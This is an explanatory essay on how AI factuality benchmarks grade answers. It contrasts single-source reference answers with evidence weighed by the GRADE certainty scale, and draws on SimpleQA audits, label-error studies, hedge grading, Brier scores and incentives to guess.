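# Grading Model Answers Against Weighed Evidence Rather Than Single Citations

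## Reference answers, hedges and graded evidence: the background

A factuality test measures how often an AI language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, gets its facts right. The test's makers collect questions and decide in advance on a reference answer for each, which is the answer they will accept. They put the questions to the model, compare its replies with the reference answers and report a score.

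A score can be no more reliable than the reference answers behind it. One good source is enough to establish the year two countries signed a treaty. But if the question is whether a drug lowers the risk of stroke, there may be twenty studies that vary in size and quality and may well disagree. A single-source label is a reference answer taken from just one document, study or citation. A weighed-evidence label states what the whole body of evidence supports and how certain that is, taking into account all the studies that bear on that question and outcome. Clinical researchers have written such statements for decades and share a scale for rating certainty. Most tests of AI models still use one fixed answer, often from one source.

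### How a factuality test works

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a test of short factual questions, gives an example. The question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A grader, which can be a person but here is another language model with written instructions, compares the model's answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, even if the model adds the minutes of the goals. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. An answer that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged, so a model that names Weghorst but adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it is not sure, is graded incorrect.

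Grading each answer as correct, incorrect or declined can show differences between models that a single percentage does not. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets the other 40 wrong, while model B gets 10 wrong and declines 30. They tie on correct answers, but OpenAI describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, and B is clearly better by that standard.

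The grader normally doesn't check answers against outside facts. *EmbGen* (2026), a paper on teaching models from reassembled texts, tells the grader to use only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Every checkable claim in the model's answer must follow from the reference answer. This is reasonable, because a grader that relied on its own opinions would add its own mistakes, and it would be unclear what the score measured. But any error in the reference answer then carries over into the score, and a true statement can lose marks because the reference answer omits it.

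### Source faithfulness, factual correctness and honesty

Suppose a newspaper article says a bridge opened in 1931, when it actually opened in 1932. If a model is given the article and answers "1931", its answer shows source faithfulness because the article supports everything in it. The answer lacks factual correctness, which depends on what is true regardless of the source. An answer of "1932" would be factually correct but unfaithful to the article.

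Honesty means saying what one believes. Someone who trusts the article and answers "1931" is honest but wrong. If they instead answer "1932" in order to mislead, they are being dishonest even though the answer is correct. Researchers have to infer what a model believes from its behaviour elsewhere, so a factuality score alone cannot settle whether the model is honest.

### Hedges and calibration

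A hedge is wording that signals less than full certainty, such as "probably" or "may". Hedges can tell readers how well a claim is supported, though they have a poor reputation because writers sometimes use them to avoid committing to a claim. A hedge is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches the strength of the support. If one newspaper gives 1931 for the bridge and the city's records give 1932, "very probably 1932" seems about right, and "nobody knows" is much too weak.

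Researchers can check calibration directly when models state their confidence as a number. OpenAI asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, then compared confidence with accuracy over many questions. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions for which it states 75% confidence. The 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence, although their accuracy did rise with it. OpenAI also asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of an answer as a sign of confidence. The best calibrated model by that measure was o1-preview, for which an answer's frequency roughly equalled its accuracy.

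Both checks require many questions with known answers, because a single case is weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster who says 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time. But many important questions have no answer key. Studies can only estimate the true effect of a drug, for example. For a hedge on such a question, calibration has to mean matching the strength of the evidence, which someone must first establish.

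Test makers have not agreed on how a grader should treat a hedged answer. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), a test for voice systems, accepts hedging as long as the correct answer is there. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the grader must ignore "linguistic cues", so "it was Weghorst" and "it may have been Weghorst" get the same grade. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters, counts uncertainty, like refusal, as a non-answer. The same hedged sentence could therefore earn full credit from one grader and none from another. None of these graders measures whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt, which requires a separate measure.

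The usual one is the Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Assigning a probability of 80% to a true claim gives a score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while assigning 80% to a false claim gives 0.64. A probability of 50% gives 0.25 in either case. The score for a set of claims is the average of their individual scores.

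Because the Brier score squares the error, speakers get the best average score by stating the probability they actually hold. Suppose that claims of some kind are true with frequency *q*, and a speaker gives each of them probability *p*. The average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The speaker controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 0.75, a speaker who says "75%" scores 0.1875 on average, while "100%" and "50%" both score 0.25. A plain count of correct answers gives no such incentive, because a wild guess isn't penalized. However, the Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't grade "probably", and it requires an outcome of 0 or 1, which the drug question doesn't provide.

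### How medicine came to weigh whole bodies of evidence

Doctors had to deal with many conflicting studies long before anyone tested a language model. In his 1972 book *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, the British medical researcher Archie Cochrane urged health services to spend their limited money on care that proper evaluations had shown to work. He put particular weight on randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. According to Cochrane, the organisation named after him, in 1979 he called it "a great criticism of our profession" that nobody had organised a regularly updated summary of all the relevant trials.

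That same year the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination published one of the earliest evidence hierarchies, a ranking of study types by how well their designs protect against error. Randomised trials were level I. Cohort and case-control studies, in which researchers observe who received a treatment and who fell ill but do not assign treatments, were level II. Expert opinion was level III. The scheme was easy to understand and apply, but Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004), in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, judged it too simple. A ranking of designs offers little help in assessing the combined evidence from several studies on one question. It also leaves unclear whether small, badly designed trials or trials that contradict one another still count as level I, and whether a convincing observational study can rank above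 level II.

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a defined question, using a method the reviewers fix in advance. Where possible, they also pool the results statistically, in a meta-analysis. In 1992 a group under Thomas Chalmers and Frederick Mosteller at Harvard compared thirty years of expert advice on heart attacks, taken from review articles and textbook chapters, with what a running meta-analysis would have shown at the time. Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers recount the findings in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). Once the pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs work, 13 years passed before more than half the experts recommended them, even if only for specific cases. For antiplatelet drugs the lag was 10 years. Experts had also overlooked the danger of one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat,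 which turned out to raise mortality.

The study covers one disease and has the benefit of hindsight. Its two narrators were also involved in the events, since Rennie handled the 1992 paper as a journal editor and Iain Chalmers was Cochrane's founding director. Even so, these limitations don't easily explain such long lags. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* stated that the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs were not established, five years after a systematic review had shown that the drugs reduce deaths. A test maker who took the reference answer from that textbook would have marked a correct answer as wrong.

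Perinatal medicine had already begun to do better. *The origins, evolution, and future of The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* (Starr, Chalmers and colleagues, 2009) describes how staff at the National Perinatal Epidemiology Unit in Oxford built a computerised register of trials in pregnancy and childbirth, which more than a hundred contributors used to write systematic reviews. Members of that team opened the first Cochrane Centre in 1992 to extend the method to the rest of health care, and the international Cochrane Collaboration followed in 1993. By 1994 its pregnancy database held 615 reviews. Cochrane published electronically from the start, so authors could revise a review when new trials came in.

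Cochrane's logo depicts a handful of early trials of corticosteroids for women about to give birth too soon, with a diamond for the pooled result. The drugs lower the risk that the baby dies. But in 2015 a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found 3.5 extra newborn deaths for every 1,000 women exposed to a programme that promoted the drugs. Iain Chalmers, who had commissioned the logo, wrote in 2016 that matters were not as simple as they had once seemed. He also reported that the new trial would not enter the Cochrane review because it had tested a campaign to spread the treatment rather than the treatment itself. In 2020 the reviewers added studies from poorer settings and were more confident than before that the drugs save newborns in both rich and poor countries. A reference answer based only on the 2015 trial would have wrongly said that the drugs increase newborn deaths,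 while one based on the older review would have been right, but rather more confident than the evidence in 2015 allowed.

### GRADE and its four levels

Readers of a review want to know how far to trust its estimate. By the end of the twentieth century, there were too many scales for rating this. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a US government review that considered 40 systems for grading a body of evidence, and a 2005 Canadian review that found nearly 50, plus 10 more that experts supplied. Some systems used numbers, some used letters, and some used both, and a grade meant little to a reader who did not know the scale.

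GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, was an attempt to replace the existing grading scales with one common system. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, it began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with those scales. They started by appraising six prominent ones. The twelve assessors agreed poorly about the merits of the six, and thought that judgements made with any of them would be hard to reproduce. Most of the assessors had helped to develop one of the six, so they were hardly neutral, but they were also criticising their own work.

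Atkins and colleagues argued that systematic reviews should not have their own level in a hierarchy of evidence, because a well-done review may find excellent trials, poor and inconsistent ones, or none at all. A reference answer supported by a systematic review is therefore not necessarily certain, and the certainty of its evidence has to be rated separately.

GRADE has largely replaced older schemes for rating evidence. By the GRADE Working Group's count, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use it, and Cochrane has adopted it for its reviews. However, *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* notes that hierarchical schemes still confuse the interpretation of evidence. Twenty years of papers have also left GRADE's own guidance scattered and partly out of date, which is the reason Guyatt (2025) gives in *Why Core GRADE is needed* for a shorter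 restatement.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be that the true effect lies in a stated range or on one side of a stated threshold. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2* that the choice of threshold matters, because the same trials may leave little doubt that a drug lowers deaths but considerable doubt that it lowers them by enough to matter to patients. Certainty here is a property of the evidence, not of the speaker, who may feel sure with very little evidence. Each rating applies to one outcome. The definitions below follow those in *Pharmacological and electronic cigarette interventions for smoking cessation in adults*, a systematic review that uses the scale.

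| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect almost surely lies close to the estimate. |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but may be substantially different. |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different from the estimate. |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate. |

These definitions are based on closeness to an estimate, while the newer formulation uses thresholds. The two approaches can differ in their results because the size of a pooled estimate may be quite wrong even when nobody doubts its direction.

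Reviewers can convey such differences in certainty through their wording. A 2020 review of corticosteroids given before preterm birth concluded that the treatment "reduces" the risk of newborn death and "probably reduces" the risk of a type of bleeding in the brain. A test maker could likewise attach a certainty level to each reference answer and give a model credit for saying "probably" when the evidence warrants it. Someone would first have to review and rate the evidence, however, and then do so again when new studies arrive. The question is whether adding certainty levels would justify that work.

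## How single-source labels are made and where they fail

SimpleQA, the test with the Weghorst question, shows how much care can go into a reference answer. OpenAI hired people as "AI trainers" to browse the web and write short questions with answers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. Most questions also had to draw a false answer from OpenAI's own GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed.

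As a last check, a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. OpenAI inspected the remaining 5.6% by hand. Half of these mismatches came from mistakes by the third trainer or the grader, and the other half, 2.8% of the sample, came from faults in the test, such as ambiguous questions or websites with conflicting answers. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 3% of the test, or around 130 questions, is faulty.

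That estimate covers only the faults that another web search can reveal. If all three trainers read the same mistaken page, or pages that copied from it, they will agree and nobody will notice the error. SimpleQA's reference answers have two sources each, but the second serves only to confirm or reject the answer from the first. Nobody weighs one against the other or records how certain the result is, so the labels have most of the weaknesses of single-source labels.

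### What happened to the disputed questions

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later rechecked SimpleQA in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed questions that were too similar or shared a source. SimpleQA had 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. With such overlap, one mistaken web page can make several reference answers wrong. After further filtering, 1,218 questions remained.

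The team then looked for conflicting sources, using the original reference pages and several models with web search. They removed 101 questions without numerical answers because the questions were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, though they corrected the reference answer where they could. They removed another 44 because the numbers in the sources were not within 5% of SimpleQA's answer. For the remaining 1,073 questions, the team gave numerical answers acceptable ranges, whereas the original grader had required a match to the last significant figure. The reference answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the grader now accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

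Haas and colleagues report the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly scores 60. If it instead answers 60 correctly, answers 10 incorrectly and declines 30, it scores about 71.

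| Step | Questions left | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources that restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile sources, non-numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
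| Reconcile sources, numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The score moved by at most one point at each of the first five steps. The three steps that dealt with reference answers then raised it by 4.4 points in total, and the acceptable ranges alone added 1.9 points with no change in the questions. Some of the rise may have come from removing questions that were hard as well as disputed. The last step removed 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly, which returned the score almost to its starting point. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would conclude that the label repairs hardly mattered.

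Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (about 12%) over conflicting sources, far more than OpenAI's 3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. This filter also favours questions with wrong reference answers, since a model that knows the truth will fail them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and models fail all 30 of those questions along with 40% of the other 970. Keeping only the failed questions leaves 418, of which 30 have wrong reference answers, so the error rate rises from 3% to 7%.

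OpenAI and Google both handled disputed questions mainly by removing them. This is sensible for measuring recall of settled facts, but it means neither version can test whether a model identifies a dispute or the side with better support.

### Four kinds of label failure

Reference answers can go wrong in four main ways.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The source contains a mistake and the label repeats it. | A newspaper gives 1931 for a bridge that opened in 1932. |
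| Outdated source | The facts or the evidence have changed since the source's information was current. | A 1987 textbook still calls the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs unproven. |
| One side of a real disagreement | Credible sources conflict, and the label takes its answer from one of them. | Estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic run from about 20 million to over 100 million. |
| True content the source lacks | The answer includes a true detail that the source omits, and the grader counts it as an error. | The reference answer is "Melbourne" and the model writes "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria". |

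A better source can fix a wrong label, and regular revision can fix an outdated one. Neither helps with a real disagreement, because any single source will still give only one side. The Melbourne error comes from the grading rule, so it would occur even with a perfect source.

### Audits of reference answers

Label errors seem to be much more common in tests of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a very difficult test across many academic fields, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built with many outside contributors. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The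 Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, forum user Metacelsus gives it as an example of a "gotcha". Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, an artificial element, and these decayed almost at once. Chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature. An expert could reasonably reject the reference answer, but a model that named a naturally occurring gas would be marked wrong.

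Scale AI responded with its own check and revised the exam's paper. It put the rate of expert disagreement at 18% for a subset of health-related questions, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. FutureHouse had an interest in finding errors that a literature search could catch. But the problem is hard to dismiss, because even Scale AI, which had an interest in finding few errors, reported 18%. Much of the gap between the two organizations' results seems to depend on how many experts must dissent for a label to count as disputed.

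However, an answer that conflicts with published evidence isn't necessarily wrong, since it can contradict one paper and agree with ten others. The 29% probably includes both plain mistakes and questions on which researchers disagree, and an auditor can separate them only by weighing the papers.

Label errors can also spread from one test to another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined 20,986 items from seven tests, some of factual knowledge and some of which answer people prefer. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, so they treated a label as suspicious if the responses of 114 models showed the reverse. A language model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong after comparing the opinions of several strong models, so it may share their mistakes. The errors came from mechanical labelling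 rules, answers copied from older tests, and items with no single defensible answer. Land and Bikel note that test makers rarely revisit labels after release, which allows wrong and outdated answers to persist.

Ambiguity remains a problem even when a test concerns only one document. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) combined items from 14 datasets in which a model must decide whether a document supports a statement, so the document should settle every case. The researchers first removed statements that nobody could verify, which left 1,749 items. Four models judged each item and gave reasons. Where a verdict differed from the label, three further model checks assessed the reasoning. People then inspected the 344 items that passed and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). Both figures are minimums because nobody inspected the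 items on which all four models agreed with the label.

Some of the ambiguous items depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. In others, the document left out part of the context, a phrase had two meanings, or it was unclear whether "1000" is a fair report of "1000.3". Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the inspected items. These were the hardest cases, but they show that careful readers can disagree about what a single document supports.

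Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous items to a separate set. After these changes, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth among nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The bad labels had therefore affected the ranking as well as the scores. MiniCheck also agreed with the original labels on the ambiguous items more often than any other model. This agreement is weak evidence of skill, because the researchers found those items by looking for labels that large models disputed.

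### A test built from disagreements

Test makers can collect disputed questions instead of removing them. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduce ElephantBench, 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would discard from training data, since these are more likely to contain rarely mentioned facts. A language model compared pairs of pages and marked those that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact. Another model turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 candidate questions. The researchers kept a question only if a web search found independent, authoritative support for both accounts and human reviewers approved it.

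The models answer from memory, without documents or web search. An answer is complete if it gives every listed account and nothing incorrect, partial if it gives only some of the accounts and nothing incorrect, and failed otherwise. The best of 32 models, Kimi-K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely, answered 45.3% partially and failed 2.4%. A test with one reference answer would have marked many of those partial answers as either correct or wrong, depending on which account the test's maker had picked.

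Models were more likely to give both accounts when the rarer one appeared on more web pages. When the number of such pages was one standard deviation higher, the share of answers that gave both accounts was 15 percentage points higher. The page counts come from a public collection because developers generally don't disclose their training data. The result is only an association, but it suggests that a model's memory of a dispute depends on how often people repeat each side, which is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

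ElephantBench shares this weakness to some extent, because it collects accounts without weighing them. Its reference answers for Mother Teresa's date of birth are 26 and 27 August 1910. One version of the question refers to sources that treat her baptism date as her true birthday, which would explain the conflict better than a list of two dates. The reference answers for Barack Obama's birthplace are Honolulu and Mombasa, so the test scores "Honolulu" alone as a partial answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts may reflect errors or misinformation. They also describe cases where a model reasoned at length, decided that one account was the consensus and left out the other. The test marks this down, although a careful reader should sometimes do the same.

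Weighed-evidence labels would give only Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, because the evidence for it is overwhelming, but would give a range of estimates for the 1918 flu.

### Correct answers with added details

Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's original grader mark each answer ten times. The answers that received inconsistent grades included hedged answers and correct answers with extra information. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) trace much of this problem to the grader's instructions. They study the labels researchers use to mark an answer as a hallucination, meaning that it contains invented or false information.

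They define two such labels. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the reference answer and *c* any claim in *a*. The notation *R* ⊨ *c* means *R* supports *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* means it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means *R* contradicts *c*. A label of 1 marks a hallucination.

Faithfulness label = 1 if *R* ⊭ *c* for at least one claim *c* in *a*, and 0 otherwise

Correctness label = 1 if, for at least one claim *c* in *a*, either *R* ⊨ ¬*c* or *c* is a specific, checkable claim that is false, and 0 otherwise

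Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The correctness and faithfulness labels are both 0 for "Paris" and both 1 for "Lyon". They are also both 1 for "Paris, founded in 1887", because the date is false. The labels differ only when the answer adds something true. "Paris, the capital of France" has a correctness label of 0, but under a strict reading of the faithfulness rule its faithfulness label is 1 if the one-word reference doesn't establish that Paris is the capital. The grader in *EmbGen* applies the faithfulness rule.

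Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three common datasets and had three small models answer each one. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using Wikipedia or a web search when the reference answer wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90.3% of those.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

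κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two annotators agreed about 90% of the time, and chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so their kappa was roughly (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, or 0.81 using the unrounded figures.

Seven language models then graded the same answers under two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer did not support. The correctness prompt limited hallucinations to contradictions and false specific details, and included the rule that absence from the reference is not contradiction. The table gives each grader's kappa with the human annotator under each prompt, faithfulness first.

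| Grader | Answers by Llama-3-8B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | Answers by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
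| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 cases. In the most extreme result, GPT-5.4, a strong model, followed the faithfulness prompt so strictly that it flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers the annotator had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it had already flagged few correct answers. Llama-3-8B became too lenient under the correctness prompt and missed most of Mistral's false answers.

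The correctness prompt was also longer and contained a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To check, the researchers wrote a short correctness prompt and a long faithfulness prompt, and ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini. Nearly all of the improvement came from the criterion. Switching from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa from 0.409 to 0.714 with the short prompts and from 0.305 to 0.739 with the long ones. Adding the decision tree raised kappa by 0.025 for the correctness prompt and lowered it by about 0.10 for the faithfulness prompt.

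A further experiment tested whether added details caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had a model delete everything except the core answer, without rewriting any words. People checked the results and rejected two. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. Added details thus explain more than half of the false alarms, but not all of them.

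The study is limited to short English questions and answers from three small models. More than a quarter of the answers broke off at a length limit, and the main labels come from one person. These limits seem unlikely to reverse the main result, since the effect was large and GPT-5-mini showed it in all three datasets. Valjakka and colleagues stress that faithfulness is the right criterion for a summary, which should add nothing to its source, but it is a mistake to apply it in a test meant to measure truth.

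### When a single source is enough

A single source is enough when it records the fact directly and other competent sources would agree. For example, an official match report can settle who scored a goal. The answer must also be stable, or the question must specify a date. SimpleQA's requirement of a single, indisputable answer that doesn't change over time describes such questions well. A second source can still catch mistakes, and measured quantities need an acceptable range.

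Even for these questions, the grader should penalise contradictions and false additions, not every detail the reference answer omits. A 3% label error rate is tolerable only while models are far from a perfect score. When two models score around 95%, faulty labels can account for much of the answers still marked wrong.

The source document is by definition the right standard for judging a summary, although *Verifying the Verifiers* shows that some items will need an "ambiguous" label.

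One source is not enough when the answer is an estimate or an inference from several studies, as it is for most questions about whether a treatment works, what caused an event or how many people died in a pandemic. Even a source with no mistakes may report an unusual result, and the reader cannot tell without looking at other sources.

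## How a single-source label misjudges a calibrated hedge

Many people in poorer countries go without cataract surgery because they can't afford it. Cochrane's *Interventions to improve access to cataract surgical services* found two studies of ways to make the surgery easier to get. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) uses the result on waiving fees to show how reviewers should word a finding. People who didn't have to pay were 1.94 times as likely to have the surgery. The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio ran from 1.14 to 3.31, so the data are compatible with anything from a 14% increase to more than a tripling.

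The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low because the interval is wide (imprecision) and because the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question (indirectness). Santesso and colleagues warn that if the reviewers reported the increase without the rating, readers could conclude that waiving fees does increase uptake, when this is uncertain. Cochrane tells the public that free surgery "may increase uptake", and "may" is GRADE's usual word for low certainty.

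Now suppose a test maker writes the reference answer "waiving fees increases uptake" based on a research summary from Sightsavers, a charity that works to prevent blindness. The summary describes a randomised trial in which 31.1% of people had the surgery when it was free and 14.4% when it was low-cost. A test maker who read the review *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* instead might have written a more cautious label, because it describes a Chinese trial of several subsidy levels as finding "relatively small increases", mostly among men. Whether or not these are the same trial, the label depends on which source the test maker read.

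### Three ways to grade "it may increase uptake"

A grader with this label can treat the hedged answer in three ways.

| What the grader does with the hedge | "It increases uptake" | "It may increase uptake" |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as a contradiction | Correct | Incorrect |
| Treats it as a failure to answer | Correct | Not attempted |
| Ignores it | Correct | Correct |

The hedged answer fits the evidence better than the flat one but never scores higher under any of these treatments, though each has some logic. "May" implies that the question is open, while the label presents it as settled. "May increase" is also compatible with no increase, so it arguably neither confirms nor denies the label. A grader could also consider only that both answers point the same way.

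Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) print the full instructions for SimpleQA's grader in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. SimpleQA would exclude the cataract question, which has no indisputable answer, but other test makers have adopted its grading scheme. Under that scheme, hedging an answer doesn't change its grade. A wrong answer is still marked wrong when it is hedged, as in the Weghorst example. If a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that it isn't sure, the answer is marked correct.

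Under a separate rule for numbers, if the reference answer is 120k, then "around 100k" and "more than 50k" both count as not attempted, because they "neither confirm nor contradict" it. The grade on the cataract question may thus depend on where the model puts its doubt. "It increases uptake, though I'm not sure" contains the whole reference answer and should pass. "It may increase uptake" puts the doubt inside the claim, much like "more than 50k", so a grader could reasonably mark it as not attempted. This is unfortunate, because the second wording describes the uncertainty in the evidence rather than only the speaker's own doubt.

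Haas and colleagues changed the rule for answers that list several possibilities. Under the original instructions, an answer that offered three possible pairs of names for the Obama children counted as "incorrect". Under the revised ones, it counts as "not attempted" unless the model eventually commits to one pair. The grader then judges that pair. They wanted to prevent a model from gaining by listing guesses until one is right.

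*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which includes a test of facts that models must recall from memory. The test's grader follows SimpleQA's scheme with different examples and an extra grade, "unknown", for when it is unclear whether the answer matches. The paper calls the share of answers marked "not attempted" the "hedging rate". The name is misleading. If the grader treats hedges as SimpleQA's does, "probably Corpus Christi" is marked correct and doesn't raise the hedging rate, while "I don't know" does. GPT-5 mini's hedging rate of 67.6% means that about two thirds of its answers were marked "not attempted", not that two thirds contained "probably". The "Hedged" column in the SimpleQA Verified results table has the same meaning.

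### How the labels can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, 100 claims that a treatment works each have one positive study behind them. Once all the evidence is weighed, 60 of the claims hold up and 40 do not.

Model A gives every claim a probability of 1. Model B has learned how often such findings hold up and gives each claim a probability of 0.6. Model C also distinguishes stronger studies from weaker ones. It gives 0.9 to 50 claims, of which 45 hold up, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 hold up.

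Under single-source labels, all 100 claims count as true because the one study behind each was positive. A gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible, and B gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. C scores 0.01 on half the claims and 0.49 on the other half, for an average of 0.25.

Measured against the outcomes the full evidence supports, A scores 0 on 60 claims and 1 on 40, for an average of 0.40. B averages (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. C averages 0.09 on its confident claims and 0.21 on its doubtful ones, or 0.15 overall.

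| Model | Score against single-source labels | Score against the full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: always certain | 0 (best) | 0.40 (worst) |
| B: always 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| C: 90% or 30% | 0.25 (worst) | 0.15 (best) |

Single-source labels completely reverse the ranking, putting the model whose answers best reflect the evidence last. B's answer of 60% for every claim doesn't help anyone choose between the claims, but it is still much closer to the truth than A's certainty.

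How much this matters depends on how often single studies hold up. Let *q* be the share of claims that do, and suppose B gives every claim a probability of *q*. Against the full evidence, A scores 1 − *q* and B scores *q*(1 − *q*), so B is better by (1 − *q*)². Against the single-source labels, A scores 0 and B scores (1 − *q*)². Grading against the labels therefore puts B behind A by the same margin that B should be ahead. When 95% of claims hold up, the margin is only 0.0025, and a test maker can safely ignore it. At 60% it is 0.16, and at 30% it is 0.49.

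The example assumes that the full evidence eventually gives a clear yes or no, which it hasn't done for the cataract question.

### Why binary grading rewards guessing

Most tests don't ask for probabilities, so a model's best strategy depends on the marks for right, wrong and missing answers. A binary grader gives 1 point for an acceptable answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model graded this way can never get its best expected score by abstaining.

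Under binary grading, an abstention scores 0 whatever the truth is. A question has finitely many plausible answers, and the grader must accept at least one that isn't an abstention. The chances that the grader will accept each of these answers therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above 0. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a random guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

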